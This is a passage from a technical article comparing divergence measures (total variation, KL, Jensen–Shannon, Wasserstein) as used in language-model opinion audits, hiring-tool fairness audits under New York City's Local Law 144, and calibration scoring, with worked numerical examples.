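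A low TV does not guarantee a low KL, because a model that never gives a very rare answer can have a tiny TV but an infinite KL. An auditor can limit KL only by knowing something else as well. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, prove a limit that also uses q_min, the smallest share that the model gives to any answer:

KL(P, Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2 × TV(P, Q)² / q_min)

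With a TV of 0.05, this limit is 0.049 if the model's smallest share is 0.10, but 1.79 if it is 0.001. An auditor who has only a sample of answers may not know the smallest share well enough to calculate the limit.

A low TV guarantees a low JSD, because JSD is never more than TV × ln 2. It reaches that limit when all the differing probability is on outcomes that are possible under only one of the two distributions. JSD is also at least TV²/2, which follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to each half of the JSD formula. These limits are wide enough to allow reversals such as the one between Models B and C.

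### From TV to Wasserstein distance

Suppose a question has K ordered answers, one unit apart. Any plan that turns one distribution into another must move at least TV of the probability to a different answer, and each move covers at least one step. There is also a plan that moves no more than TV, and no move can cover more than K − 1 steps. So

TV(P, Q) ≤ W(P, Q) ≤ (K − 1) × TV(P, Q)

Gibbs and Su give a more general version, in which the lower limit is TV times the smallest distance between two outcomes and the upper limit is TV times the largest. The two limits are equal if every pair of answers is one unit apart, as Williams and colleagues assume for unordered questions.

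Here are all of these limits for the three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on TV, from KL | 0.123 | 0.249 | none |
| Actual TV | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit on KL, from TV and smallest share | 0.069 | 0.588 | none |
| Actual KL | 0.030 | 0.124 | infinite |
| Limits on JSD, from TV | 0.003 to 0.055 | 0.020 to 0.139 | 0.005 to 0.069 |
| Actual JSD | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
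| Limits on Wasserstein, from TV | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Actual Wasserstein | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Model A's Wasserstein distance is at its upper limit because A moves probability from one end of the scale to the other. Models B and C move probability only one step, so their distances are at their lower limits.

If one model's TV is more than K − 1 times another's, Wasserstein distance can't reverse their order. Even if the model with the lower TV moved all of its misplaced probability from one end of the scale to the other, its Wasserstein distance would still be less than the other model's TV, and so less than the other model's Wasserstein distance. On the crime question, K − 1 is 3 and B's TV is only 2.5 times A's, so the reversal is possible. If A had moved 0.06 instead of 0.08, its Wasserstein distance would have been 0.18, and it would have ranked ahead of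 B on both measures.

The required ratio is 9 on a ten-point scale. With only two possible answers, the ratio is 1, so the measures always agree. If the steps are unequal, the ratio is the length of the scale divided by the smallest step, which is 5 for the town council's need scores.

Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, as in *ChronoCulture*, can never exceed TV, so a model with a TV of at most 0.05 will also pass a threshold of 0.05 on scaled Wasserstein distance. But an auditor would need a scaled Wasserstein distance of at most about 0.017 to guarantee a TV of at most 0.05 on a four-answer question.

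Failures carry over in the opposite direction. If scaled Wasserstein distance is above 0.05, TV must also be above 0.05 and KL above 0.005. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) recommends this kind of inference for samples of continuous data, where Wasserstein distance is much easier to estimate than TV or KL.

### Continuous scores

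On continuous scores, the lower limit on Wasserstein distance disappears, because two different scores can be arbitrarily close. Suppose a lender's model gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second version rounds them to two decimal places. Rounding moves a score by 0.0025 on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.0025. Rounding to four decimal places would reduce it to 0.000025, but the TV is 1 in both cases.

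Now suppose a third version raises one score in 100 by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its TV from the original is 0.01 and its Wasserstein distance is 0.005. Rounding to two decimal places gives 100 times that TV but half that Wasserstein distance. On continuous scores, Wasserstein distance can reverse a ranking by TV, however large the ratio between the two TVs.

The upper limit survives if the scale has a maximum length. On log-odds, which have no maximum or minimum, it disappears too.

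The Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores can also be small when their acceptance rates differ greatly. If every man scores 0.501 and every woman scores 0.499, the distance is only 0.002, but a cut-off of 0.500 accepts all the men and none of the women. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) shows that spread-out scores limit this gap. If neither group's scores are ever more than C times as dense as an even spread between 0 and 1, the shares of the two groups above any cut-off differ by at most 2√(C × W), where W is the Wasserstein distance. With C = 2 and W = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.09.

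### Measures as sets of tests

TV and Wasserstein distance both measure how different two distributions can look when only certain tests are allowed. A test gives each output a number, and the auditor compares the average number under the two distributions. TV is the largest gap between these averages that any test with values between 0 and 1 can produce, whether the test is a yes-or-no question or a graded score.

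Wasserstein distance is the largest gap between two distributions' average values on any test whose value changes by no more than the ground distance between outputs. One such test counts the steps from "very safe". It averages 1.00 for the target, 1.24 for Model A, 1.20 for B and 0.90 for C. The models' gaps from the target, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.10, equal their Wasserstein distances. The definition of TV excludes this test because the test's values run from 0 to 3, which is too wide a range.

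Total variation (TV) distance allows tests that Wasserstein distance does not. For example, a test can equal 1 if a hiring score ends in .1 and 0 otherwise, so it drops from 1 to 0 between scores of 50.1 and 50.2. Wasserstein distance allows a test to change by at most 0.1 between those scores.

Other sets of tests give other measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses only tests of whether the score is at or below t, for any threshold t. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) also uses restricted sets of tests, to measure errors in stated probabilities.

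KL does not fit this pattern exactly. As Agrawal and Horel explain, it allows any test g with bounded values but subtracts a penalty for extreme ones:

KL(P, Q) = the largest possible value of: average of g under P − ln(average of e^g under Q)

A test can give "not at all safe" the value t and every other answer zero. Its average in the target is then 0.10t. Model C never gives that answer, so the penalty is ln 1, which is zero, and the result grows without limit as the auditor increases t. For Models A and B, which do give the answer, the penalty eventually grows faster than the average.

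One family of measures is defined by sets of tests, and another, which includes KL, contains measures that depend only on the ratios between probabilities. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, apart from a trivial case, TV is the only measure in both families, so no set of tests would make the largest gap equal to KL.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which differences count. An auditor who knows how people will use the results can choose the tests directly. If the police department cares only about the share of residents who feel "not at all safe" and the average need for help, the largest gap on those two tests is 0.08 for Model A, 0.04 for B and 0.10 for C. This ranks the models B, A, C, an order that none of the four measures in the first table gives. However, the audit would miss errors on all other tests, including B's error of 0.20 on "very safe".

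### Averaging over questions

Most opinion audits average over many questions, which can hide or create a reversal. Suppose the survey has a second question, also with four equally spaced answers. Model A moves 0.20 of the probability by one step, B moves 0.10 by three steps, and C moves 0.16 by three steps.

| | Crime: TV | Crime: Wasserstein | Second: TV | Second: Wasserstein | Average TV | Average Wasserstein |
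|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

TV and Wasserstein distance give different rankings of A and B on both questions, but A has the better average on both measures. A reader who saw only the averages would miss the disagreement.

The opposite happens with B and C. On both measures, C does better on the crime question and B does better on the second question. But C has the better average TV and B has the better average Wasserstein distance, because C's errors on the second question move probability much farther. A reader needs the results for each question to find either problem.

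The same limits apply to averages across questions. If every question has K equally spaced answers, the average Wasserstein distance lies between the average TV and K − 1 times the average TV, so the same ratio rules out a reversal. Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages, but one infinite KL divergence makes the average KL infinite.

Grief-Albert and colleagues published average TV and Wasserstein distances on four-answer questions from real surveys for seven models that stated percentages, six that played respondents, and a uniform guess. In these 14 cases, the average Wasserstein distance was 1.5 to 2.2 times the average TV, well inside the limits of 1 and 3.

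The 14 cases form 91 pairs, and the two measures rank 13 of them differently. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, when it played respondents, was clearly worse than the uniform guess on TV (0.372 against 0.271) but slightly better on Wasserstein distance (0.573 against 0.582). Its TV was about 1.4 times that of the uniform guess, and the measures agreed on the order of every pair with a larger TV ratio. The threefold ratio was therefore much stricter than necessary on this benchmark, although an auditor would need it for models that, like Model A, move answers from one end of the scale to the other.

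## Fairness audits: scores compared between groups

An employer turns a hiring tool's scores into decisions by applying a cut-off. An auditor can compare two groups' scores at that cut-off, at another one, or over the whole range, and these comparisons can give opposite verdicts on the same tool.

The usual target is demographic parity. For scores, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, define it to mean that the same share of each group must score at or above any cut-off the employer chooses. Groups that meet this condition have identical score distributions, so every divergence measure between them is zero.

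Demographic parity takes no account of qualifications. Equal opportunity, an alternative target, compares only the people in each group who are qualified for the good outcome. The methods below would work for that target too, but an employer seldom finds out which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

### The gap at every cut-off

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let S_m(t) and S_w(t) be the shares of men and women who score at least t. These are the two selection rates if the employer sets the cut-off at t. The gap between them is

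G(t) = S_m(t) − S_w(t)

Plotted against t, the gap forms a curve. It starts at zero, because a cut-off of 0 selects everyone. Where the curve is positive, the cut-off favours men, and where it is negative, the cut-off favours women. Most fairness criteria for scores reduce this curve to one number:

| Criterion | What it takes from the curve |
|---|---|
| Gap at the deployed cut-off c | The size of G(c) |
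| Gap in shares above the median | The size of G at the median score of all applicants |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | The largest size of G(t) at any cut-off |
| Wasserstein distance | The average size of G(t) over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 |
| Gap in mean scores | The average of G(t) with its sign, so that positive and negative parts cancel |

The Wasserstein distance is the gap in selection rates averaged over all cut-offs. If there are as many men as women, they can be paired in order of score, starting with the lowest-scoring man and the lowest-scoring woman. The Wasserstein distance is the average difference in score within these pairs. A cut-off splits a pair, selecting one person and rejecting the other, when it falls between their scores, so 40% of all cut-offs split a pair whose scores are 0.40 apart. At any given cut-off, every split pair favours the same group, because the pairs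 are in rank order. The share of split pairs is therefore the gap in selection rates, and its average over all cut-offs is the average difference within pairs.

The last row of the table has a similar explanation. A person with a score of 0.7 passes 70% of all cut-offs, so a group's mean score is its selection rate averaged over all cut-offs.

The Wasserstein distance is the average gap across cut-offs and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (K-S) is the largest, so the Wasserstein distance is never larger than K-S. K-S is never larger than TV, because TV is the largest gap on any event and "scores at least t" is one such event. If an auditor can show that K-S is at most 0.05, then the gap at every cut-off, the Wasserstein distance and the gap in means are all at most 0.05. When selection rates are low, however, the ratio between the two groups' rates can be low even if the gap is small.

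### Two tools with a cut-off of 0.5

Two hypothetical tools each score equal numbers of men and women, and the employer selects everyone who scores at least 0.5. Tool 1 gives half the men 0.45 and half 0.55, and gives half the women 0.05 and half 0.95. Tool 2 gives every man 0.501 and every woman 0.499.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50% | 100% |
| Women selected | 50% | 0% |
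| Ratio of selection rates | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio of shares above the median | 1 | 0 |
| Gap in mean scores | 0 | 0.002 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.50 | 1 |
| TV | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.002 |

With a pass mark of 0.05 on the Wasserstein distance, an auditor would fail Tool 1, which selects men and women equally, and pass Tool 2, which rejects every woman. Both tools get the worst possible score on total variation (TV). If the cut-off never changes, Tool 2 is the unfair one.

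The answer is less simple if the employer may change the cut-off. With Tool 1, a cut-off of 0.6 would reject all the men and select half the women, while a cut-off of 0.4 would select all the men and still only half the women. So Tool 1 could disadvantage either sex, depending on whether the employer raised or lowered the cut-off. With Tool 2, almost any other cut-off would treat men and women alike.

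However, it would do so only by selecting everyone or no one, and an employer with ten vacancies and 100 applicants can't do either. The employer would take the ten highest scorers, all of whom are men. When the number of places is fixed, only the order of the applicants matters, so a lead of 0.002 has the same effect as a lead of 0.5.

An auditor can allow for this by averaging the gap over the share of applicants rejected instead of over scores. With ties broken at random, the average gap is then 0.25 for Tool 1 and 0.50 for Tool 2, which reverses the tools' ranking by Wasserstein distance. This method replaces scores with ranks, a form of rescaling that can change Wasserstein distances a great deal.

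The ordinary Wasserstein distance treats all cut-offs from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the auditor knows that this employer always chooses a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6, averaging over that range makes more sense and gives 0.25 for Tool 1 and 0.01 for Tool 2. If the range is 0.45 to 0.55, the averages are 0 and 0.02, and Tool 2 is worse. Giving some cut-offs more weight has the same effect as stretching that part of the scale before computing the distance. In the extreme case, a test at the deployed cut-off puts all the weight on one point. Much of the disagreement between these criteria therefore comes from different assumptions about which cut-offs an employer will use, and an auditor can often find that out by asking.

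### New York City's median

New York City's first draft of the rules for Local Law 144 had auditors compare groups by mean score, dividing each group's mean by the highest group mean. The city then replaced this with a comparison of the share of each group scoring above the median, which the final rules require.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, argued that both versions can miss large differences. In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The means are equal and so are the shares above the median, which makes both of the city's ratios 1 however much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, the selection rates at other cut-offs are:

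| Cut-off | Narrow group selected | Wide group selected | Gap | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 19.0 points | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0 points | 0.20 |

An auditor who subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's would find the tool equally unfair at cut-offs of 40 and 60, but to different groups. One who divides the rates would find little unfairness at 40 and severe unfairness to the narrow group at 60. The narrow group's ratio can fall almost to zero at high cut-offs, while the wide group's ratio can't fall below 0.5 at cut-offs under 50, because at least half of that group is selected there. Averaging the ratio over all cut-offs will therefore tend to show bias against the narrow group, even though the differences in selection rates are symmetrical.

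In another of their examples, the lower halves of the two groups have the same scores, but the upper half clusters around 70 in one group and around 80 in the other. About half of each group is above the median. If the clusters are tight, the employer using a cut-off of 75 selects almost nobody from the first group and half of the second.

Under the draft rule on means, a vendor could also have improved its result by renumbering its scale. Adding 100 to every score and to the cut-off would leave every decision the same but raise the ratio of means from 0.83 (50 to 60) to 0.94 (150 to 160). Shares above the median would not change, so the city was right to prefer them.

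Invented distributions show only that a problem is possible. Filippi and colleagues also obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and selected candidates at a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They compared the models' results by gender and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons, and used 0.80 as the pass mark for every ratio. In 16 comparisons, the median and the company's cut-off gave the same verdict on every group. In the other four, all by ethnicity, they disagreed about one group:

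| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| predictor1 | Black | 0.800 (pass) | 0.786 (fail) |
| predictor2 | Asian | 0.799 (fail) | 0.912 (pass) |
| predictor3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 (pass) | 0.746 (fail) |
| predictor5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 (pass) | 0.775 (fail) |

The disagreement over predictor1 is trivial, since the two ratios are almost equal and fall on either side of the pass mark. The other three disagreements are substantial, with the ratios differing by about 0.10. The ratio of means was at least 0.84 for every group in these four models, so it would have passed all of them. The city's final measure usually gave the same verdict as this company's real decisions, though the median and the cut-off were probably close together.

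Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements, both based on the ratio of selection rates at every possible cut-off, where a cut-off is the share of applicants rejected. One takes the average ratio, and the other takes the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. They suggested a pass mark of 0.80 for both, but the two measures give opposite verdicts on five of the 20 results for ethnic groups across the four models above. For Asian candidates under predictor2, for example, the average ratio is 0.83, which is a pass, but the ratio reaches 0.80 at only half of the cut-offs, which is a fail.

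Both replacements give a cut-off that rejects 99% of applicants the same weight as one that rejects half. Filippi and colleagues allow for unequal weights and say that good ones could improve the measures considerably, but they used only equal weights. They also mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap would have to reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss many smaller differences in a small audit.

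### Audits and enforcement under Local Law 144

Under the law, the auditor of a tool that selects people reports the share of each group that the tool selected. The median applies only to tools that score people without selecting them. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and they may use test data if there is too little historical data.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.80. But an audit can report more than 20 ratios when it splits applicants by combinations of sex and ethnicity, and some of the groups are tiny, so even a fair tool would often have one low ratio by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends replacing the fixed threshold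 with significance tests suited to the size of each group, and stating explicitly when a group is too small for any verdict.

Missing data may matter more than the choice of measure. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In some audits, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so they provided no information about the tool, whichever measure was used.

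Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's review covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city promised to improve, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these bias audits.

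The department now has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including of algorithmic decisions as a priority, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not change the measure those audits use or set a pass mark.

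### The case for the deployed cut-off

A lawyer might answer the criticisms of the median by arguing that auditors don't need to compare whole distributions, because discrimination law concerns what happens to people. If the cut-off is 0.5, applicants who score 0.45 and 0.05 are both rejected, so the difference between their scores harms nobody. On this view, an auditor should compare only the groups' selection rates at the employer's cut-off.

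This argument is right when the cut-off is fixed and known. Filippi and colleagues accept it too, and say the recruitment company's scores should be treated as yes-or-no decisions. But the argument counts against New York's rule as much as against the Wasserstein distance, because the median is the deployed cut-off only for an employer that selects half its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues call the median "unrealistic" because employers set their own thresholds.

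The best argument for using the median is that a vendor may sell one tool to many employers with different cut-offs, so there is no single cut-off to test. The law needs some common point of comparison, and the median is easy to compute and hard to manipulate. But it is a poor substitute for the cut-off of an employer that interviews the top 5% of applicants, because groups that match at the median can still differ widely near the top, as the bell-curve example shows.

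The argument also fails when people use the scores for more than the cut-off. If a recruiter calls everyone above 0.5 in order of score, Tool 1 puts all the selected women (0.95) ahead of all the selected men (0.55), although the selection rates are equal. Filippi and colleagues note that the hundredth candidate in a ranked list has almost no chance, whatever the cut-off.

A sensible audit of a scoring tool would therefore report selection rates at the employer's current cut-off and at others it might plausibly use, such as those that select 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measures that cover the whole distribution, and some of the audits they collected already gave results for several cut-offs. This takes little extra work, because an auditor who has the scores can compute the rates at any cut-off.

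### Equal rates and unequal chances

Even at the deployed cut-off, two groups can have equal selection rates under very different rules. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) describes a fictitious college that takes applicants from two schools. The college gives every School A applicant a 25% chance of admission, but it admits School B applicants if and only if their grades are in the top quarter of the class.

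The college admits 25% of applicants from each school, so the ratio of admission rates is 1 and the college passes the four-fifths rule. In any single year, chance among School A's applicants could push the ratio up or down, but over several years it settles at 1. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues then compare the applicants' chances of admission. All of School A's applicants have a chance of 0.25, while a quarter of School B's have a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0. To make School B's chances match School A's, a quarter of the probability has to move by 0.75 and three-quarters has to move by 0.25, so the Wasserstein distance is

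0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

(Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use the second-order version, which gives a different number but the same conclusion.)

They present this as a case in which the Wasserstein distance detects bias and the ratio does not, but the bias is detectable mainly because the auditor compares chances of admission instead of decisions. On the same chances, K-S is 0.75 and TV is 1, so either would also have revealed the difference. If the auditor had only the decisions, both schools would have the distribution (0.25, 0.75) and every divergence measure, including the Wasserstein distance, would be zero. Comparing chances is possible when a model outputs a probability, but a college has no record of each applicant's chance of admission.

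The size of the distance is also hard to interpret. If the college admitted 10% from each school in the same two ways, the distance would fall to 0.18, although the rules would be just as different. The distance also doesn't show who is worse off. The arrangement disadvantages strong students at School A and weaker students at School B, so neither school as a whole is worse off.

### Guessing the group from the score

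Auditors can also test for parity by training a classifier to predict each person's group from their score. If it does better than chance on people outside its training data, the groups' scores must differ. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) uses such a test. Earlier researchers had used K-S, the Wasserstein distance or the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether members of one group tend to outscore members of the other.

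They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a random member of the other. Ties count as half. They prove that if scores are independent of group, the AUC is 0.5 for every classifier.

With Tool 1, a random woman outscores a random man exactly half the time, so Mann–Whitney gives 0.5, the same result as perfect parity. But a classifier can learn that extreme scores belong to women and middle scores to men, so its AUC would be 1.

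The accuracy of the best possible classifier depends on TV. If the groups are equally large, the classifier guesses the group that gets each score more often and is right (1 + TV) / 2 of the time, which is 55% for a TV of 0.10 and 100% for a TV of 1. A classifier test therefore shares TV's main weakness on continuous scores. It can separate the men and women in Tool 2 perfectly, and it would still do so if their scores differed by a millionth. In practice, a simple classifier trained on limited data will miss very fine patterns, so the test is less severe, but its result also depends on the classifier.

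Mougan and colleagues think that parity of scores is too weak a target. In their example, a model adds two features together. In one group, the first feature is spread evenly between −3 and −1 and the second follows a bell curve centred on 2. In the other group, the two distributions are swapped. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so every measure in this section is zero. But a classifier given each feature's contribution to the total can tell the groups apart much better than chance, and Mougan and colleagues count this as unequal treatment.

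It is not clear that a difference between groups on this test shows unequal treatment. The model adds the same two numbers in the same way for everyone, and only the applicants' features differ between groups. Most people would call that equal treatment. The test is more useful for prompting further questions, such as whether a feature that counts heavily against one group is relevant to the job.

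### Samples selected to look fair

All these comparisons assume that the auditor has a fair sample of the tool's outputs. A company that chooses the sample itself may make the groups look more alike than they are. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a regulator with access to the full data could detect this. The target distribution in such a check is the company's complete records rather than another group's scores.

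They used seven datasets, most based on American census records, in which the true ratio of favourable outcomes between two groups ranged from 0.30 to 0.69. They prepared samples with higher ratios by several methods and ran seven statistical tests on each sample. The tests used KL, the Wasserstein distance, K-S and maximum mean discrepancy.

Samples built to stay close to the full data in Wasserstein distance often failed the tests based on KL. On three of the datasets, the KL tests rejected every sample from several of these methods. If a sample contains a record that is very close to a real one but identical to none, the Wasserstein distance rises only slightly, while KL(sample, full data) becomes infinite. In most audits this sensitivity to zeros is a nuisance, but here it is useful, because a sample of real records should not contain anything missing from the full data.

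Even all seven tests together missed some altered samples. On three datasets, some samples with a ratio of about 0.80 or more passed every test. Two of these datasets had the highest true ratios, so the samples needed less alteration. In the third, which covered bank fraud, only about 1% of cases were positive. Low rates make detection difficult because a small change in the data can cause a large change in the ratio. If 2% of men and 1% of women get a favourable outcome and the groups are equally large, a sample with equal rates can be at a TV distance of only 0.005 from the full data.

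Larger samples made alterations easier to detect. On one dataset, some altered samples containing 10% of the records escaped detection, but none containing 20% did. Lafargue and colleagues consider a large sample the most effective safeguard. They also advise combining several tests and not letting the company freely choose which records to submit. New York's law gives employers much of that freedom. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer can rely on an audit of pooled data that contains little or nothing from its own use of the tool.

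## Calibration audits: stated confidence compared with outcomes

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 28 are right (70%). The model is 15 points overconfident on the first group and 10 points underconfident on the second. These errors partly cancel in the averages, so comparing its average confidence (78%) with its overall accuracy (73%) shows only 5 points of overconfidence.

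An auditor can keep the errors separate by pairing each stated confidence with its outcome. Gopalan and Hu compare the distribution of these pairs with a second distribution, in which a computer draws each outcome at random with the stated probability, so an answer with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of counting as right. The model is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two distributions are identical.

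| Confidence and outcome | Real outcomes | Outcomes drawn from the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, right | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 90%, wrong | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 60%, right | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 60%, wrong | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The target distribution is the observed pairs of stated confidence and outcome. An auditor can compare stated confidence with outcomes using any divergence measure, and several standard calibration scores are divergence measures under other names.

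### Calibration scores as divergence measures

The most popular score is the expected calibration error (ECE). If μ(v) is the share of events that happen among those with a stated probability of v, then

ECE = the average of |μ(v) − v| over all predictions

In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns is also 0.13, because the ECE is the total variation distance (TV) between them. Each confidence level has the same total share in both columns, so the columns differ only in how that share is split between right and wrong. Within a level, the TV is the gap between two rates, |μ(v) − v|, and averaging these gaps, weighted by each level's share, gives the ECE.

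ECE therefore has TV's properties. If a user's harm always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the stated confidence and the outcome, average harm differs from what the stated confidences imply by at most the ECE. Merging outcomes can't raise TV, so ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap was 0.514 in Khaitan and colleagues' test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, so the model's ECE was at least 0.514.

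Log loss contains a KL divergence. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Among predictions of v, the average log loss is −μ ln v − (1 − μ) ln(1 − v), which is the sum of two parts:

- μ ln(μ/v) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − v)), the KL divergence from the real rate to the stated one
- −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), the log loss that would remain if the model stated the real rate, μ, instead of v

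Averaged over all predictions, the first part is the KL divergence between the two columns, with the real outcomes as the target. In the example, the first part is 0.064 and the second is 0.582, which add up to the log loss of 0.646.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It splits in the same way, into the average of (μ − v)² and the average of μ(1 − μ). In the example, these are 0.0175 and 0.1965, which add up to a Brier score of 0.214.

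Only the first part of each score concerns calibration. The second depends on how well the stated probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, which ECE doesn't measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the example, a model that gave 73% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers.

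ECE and KL can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives 100% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets one wrong, while another gives 60% confidence to every answer and gets half of them wrong. The first has the lower ECE (0.001 against 0.10) but the higher KL divergence (infinite against 0.02), because it gave zero probability to being wrong and was wrong once.

The Wasserstein distance between the two columns requires a ground distance. Gopalan and Hu add the difference in stated probability to the difference in outcome, which is 1 if one answer is right and the other is wrong. To turn the real column into the other one, an auditor can move 0.04 from "60%, right" to "90%, right" and 0.04 from "90%, wrong" to "60%, wrong", each over a distance of 0.3. Another 0.05 must move from "90%, wrong" to "90%, right", a distance of 1. Multiplying each amount by its distance and adding the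 results gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.074. This is less than the ECE because part of the model's overconfidence at 90% cancels its underconfidence at 60%.

Smooth calibration error approximates this distance. It is the largest possible size of

the average of w(v) × (y − v)

where y is the outcome and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than v does. If the weight could jump freely between levels of confidence, the largest value would be the ECE. In the example, the best weights are −1 at 90% and −0.7 at 60%, which give 0.062. Gopalan and Hu prove that the smooth error never exceeds the Wasserstein distance and is never less than half of it.

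### A tiny change in the predictions

These measures can disagree almost completely. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, retold here as a weather forecast, there are two equally common types of day, one on which it never rains and one on which it always rains. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 49% on the dry days and 51% on the wet ones.

| | 50% every day | 49% on dry days, 51% on wet days |
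|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| KL part of log loss | 0 | 0.673 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.005 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.010 |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.240 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast. The second is slightly more accurate, but has an ECE of 0.49 because it never rains after a forecast of 49% and always rains after one of 51%. If the second forecaster's forecasts move closer to 50%, the ECE rises towards ½ and the KL part towards ln 2 (0.693), while the smooth error shrinks to zero. The ECE and the KL part then drop suddenly to zero at exactly 50%.

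TV and KL treat 49% and 51% as separate labels, and the rate of rain is wrong for each. Wasserstein distance treats them as nearly the same forecast, so an excess of dry days at one can offset an excess of wet days at the other. Gopalan and Hu also prove that changing the predictions by 0.01 on average changes the smooth error by at most 0.02.

Someone who takes both 49% and 51% to mean "about even" is no worse off with the second forecaster, and someone who studied the record could do much better by learning that 51% means certain rain. The ECE is high here because the forecasts contain more information than the stated probabilities indicate. That is a fault, but it is strange to call the second forecaster's probabilities much less trustworthy than the first's because of it.

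### Odd and even numbers of bins

Stated probabilities can take so many values that most occur only once in a sample. Gopalan and Hu note that the number of samples needed to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) as defined can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Auditors therefore usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its predicted events that happened.

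The second forecaster's binned ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With 10 or 12 equal bins, there is a boundary at 50%, so the two forecasts fall in different bins and the binned ECE is 0.49. With 11 bins, the middle one runs from about 45.5% to 54.5% and contains both forecasts. Their average is 50% and it rains on half the days, so the binned ECE is 0.

The number of bins also affects sampling error. If a perfectly calibrated model made 200 predictions spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its average ECE would be about 0.07 with ten bins and 0.10 with 20. Using fewer bins reduces this noise, but more real errors cancel out within each bin.

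Interval calibration error accounts for errors that cancel within a bin by adding the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE, then taking the lowest total that any set of bins gives. The second forecaster's total would be 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59 with ten equal bins, but 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 with 49. An auditor could still hide errors in very wide bins, but the added width would offset the reduction in ECE.

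### Distance to calibration

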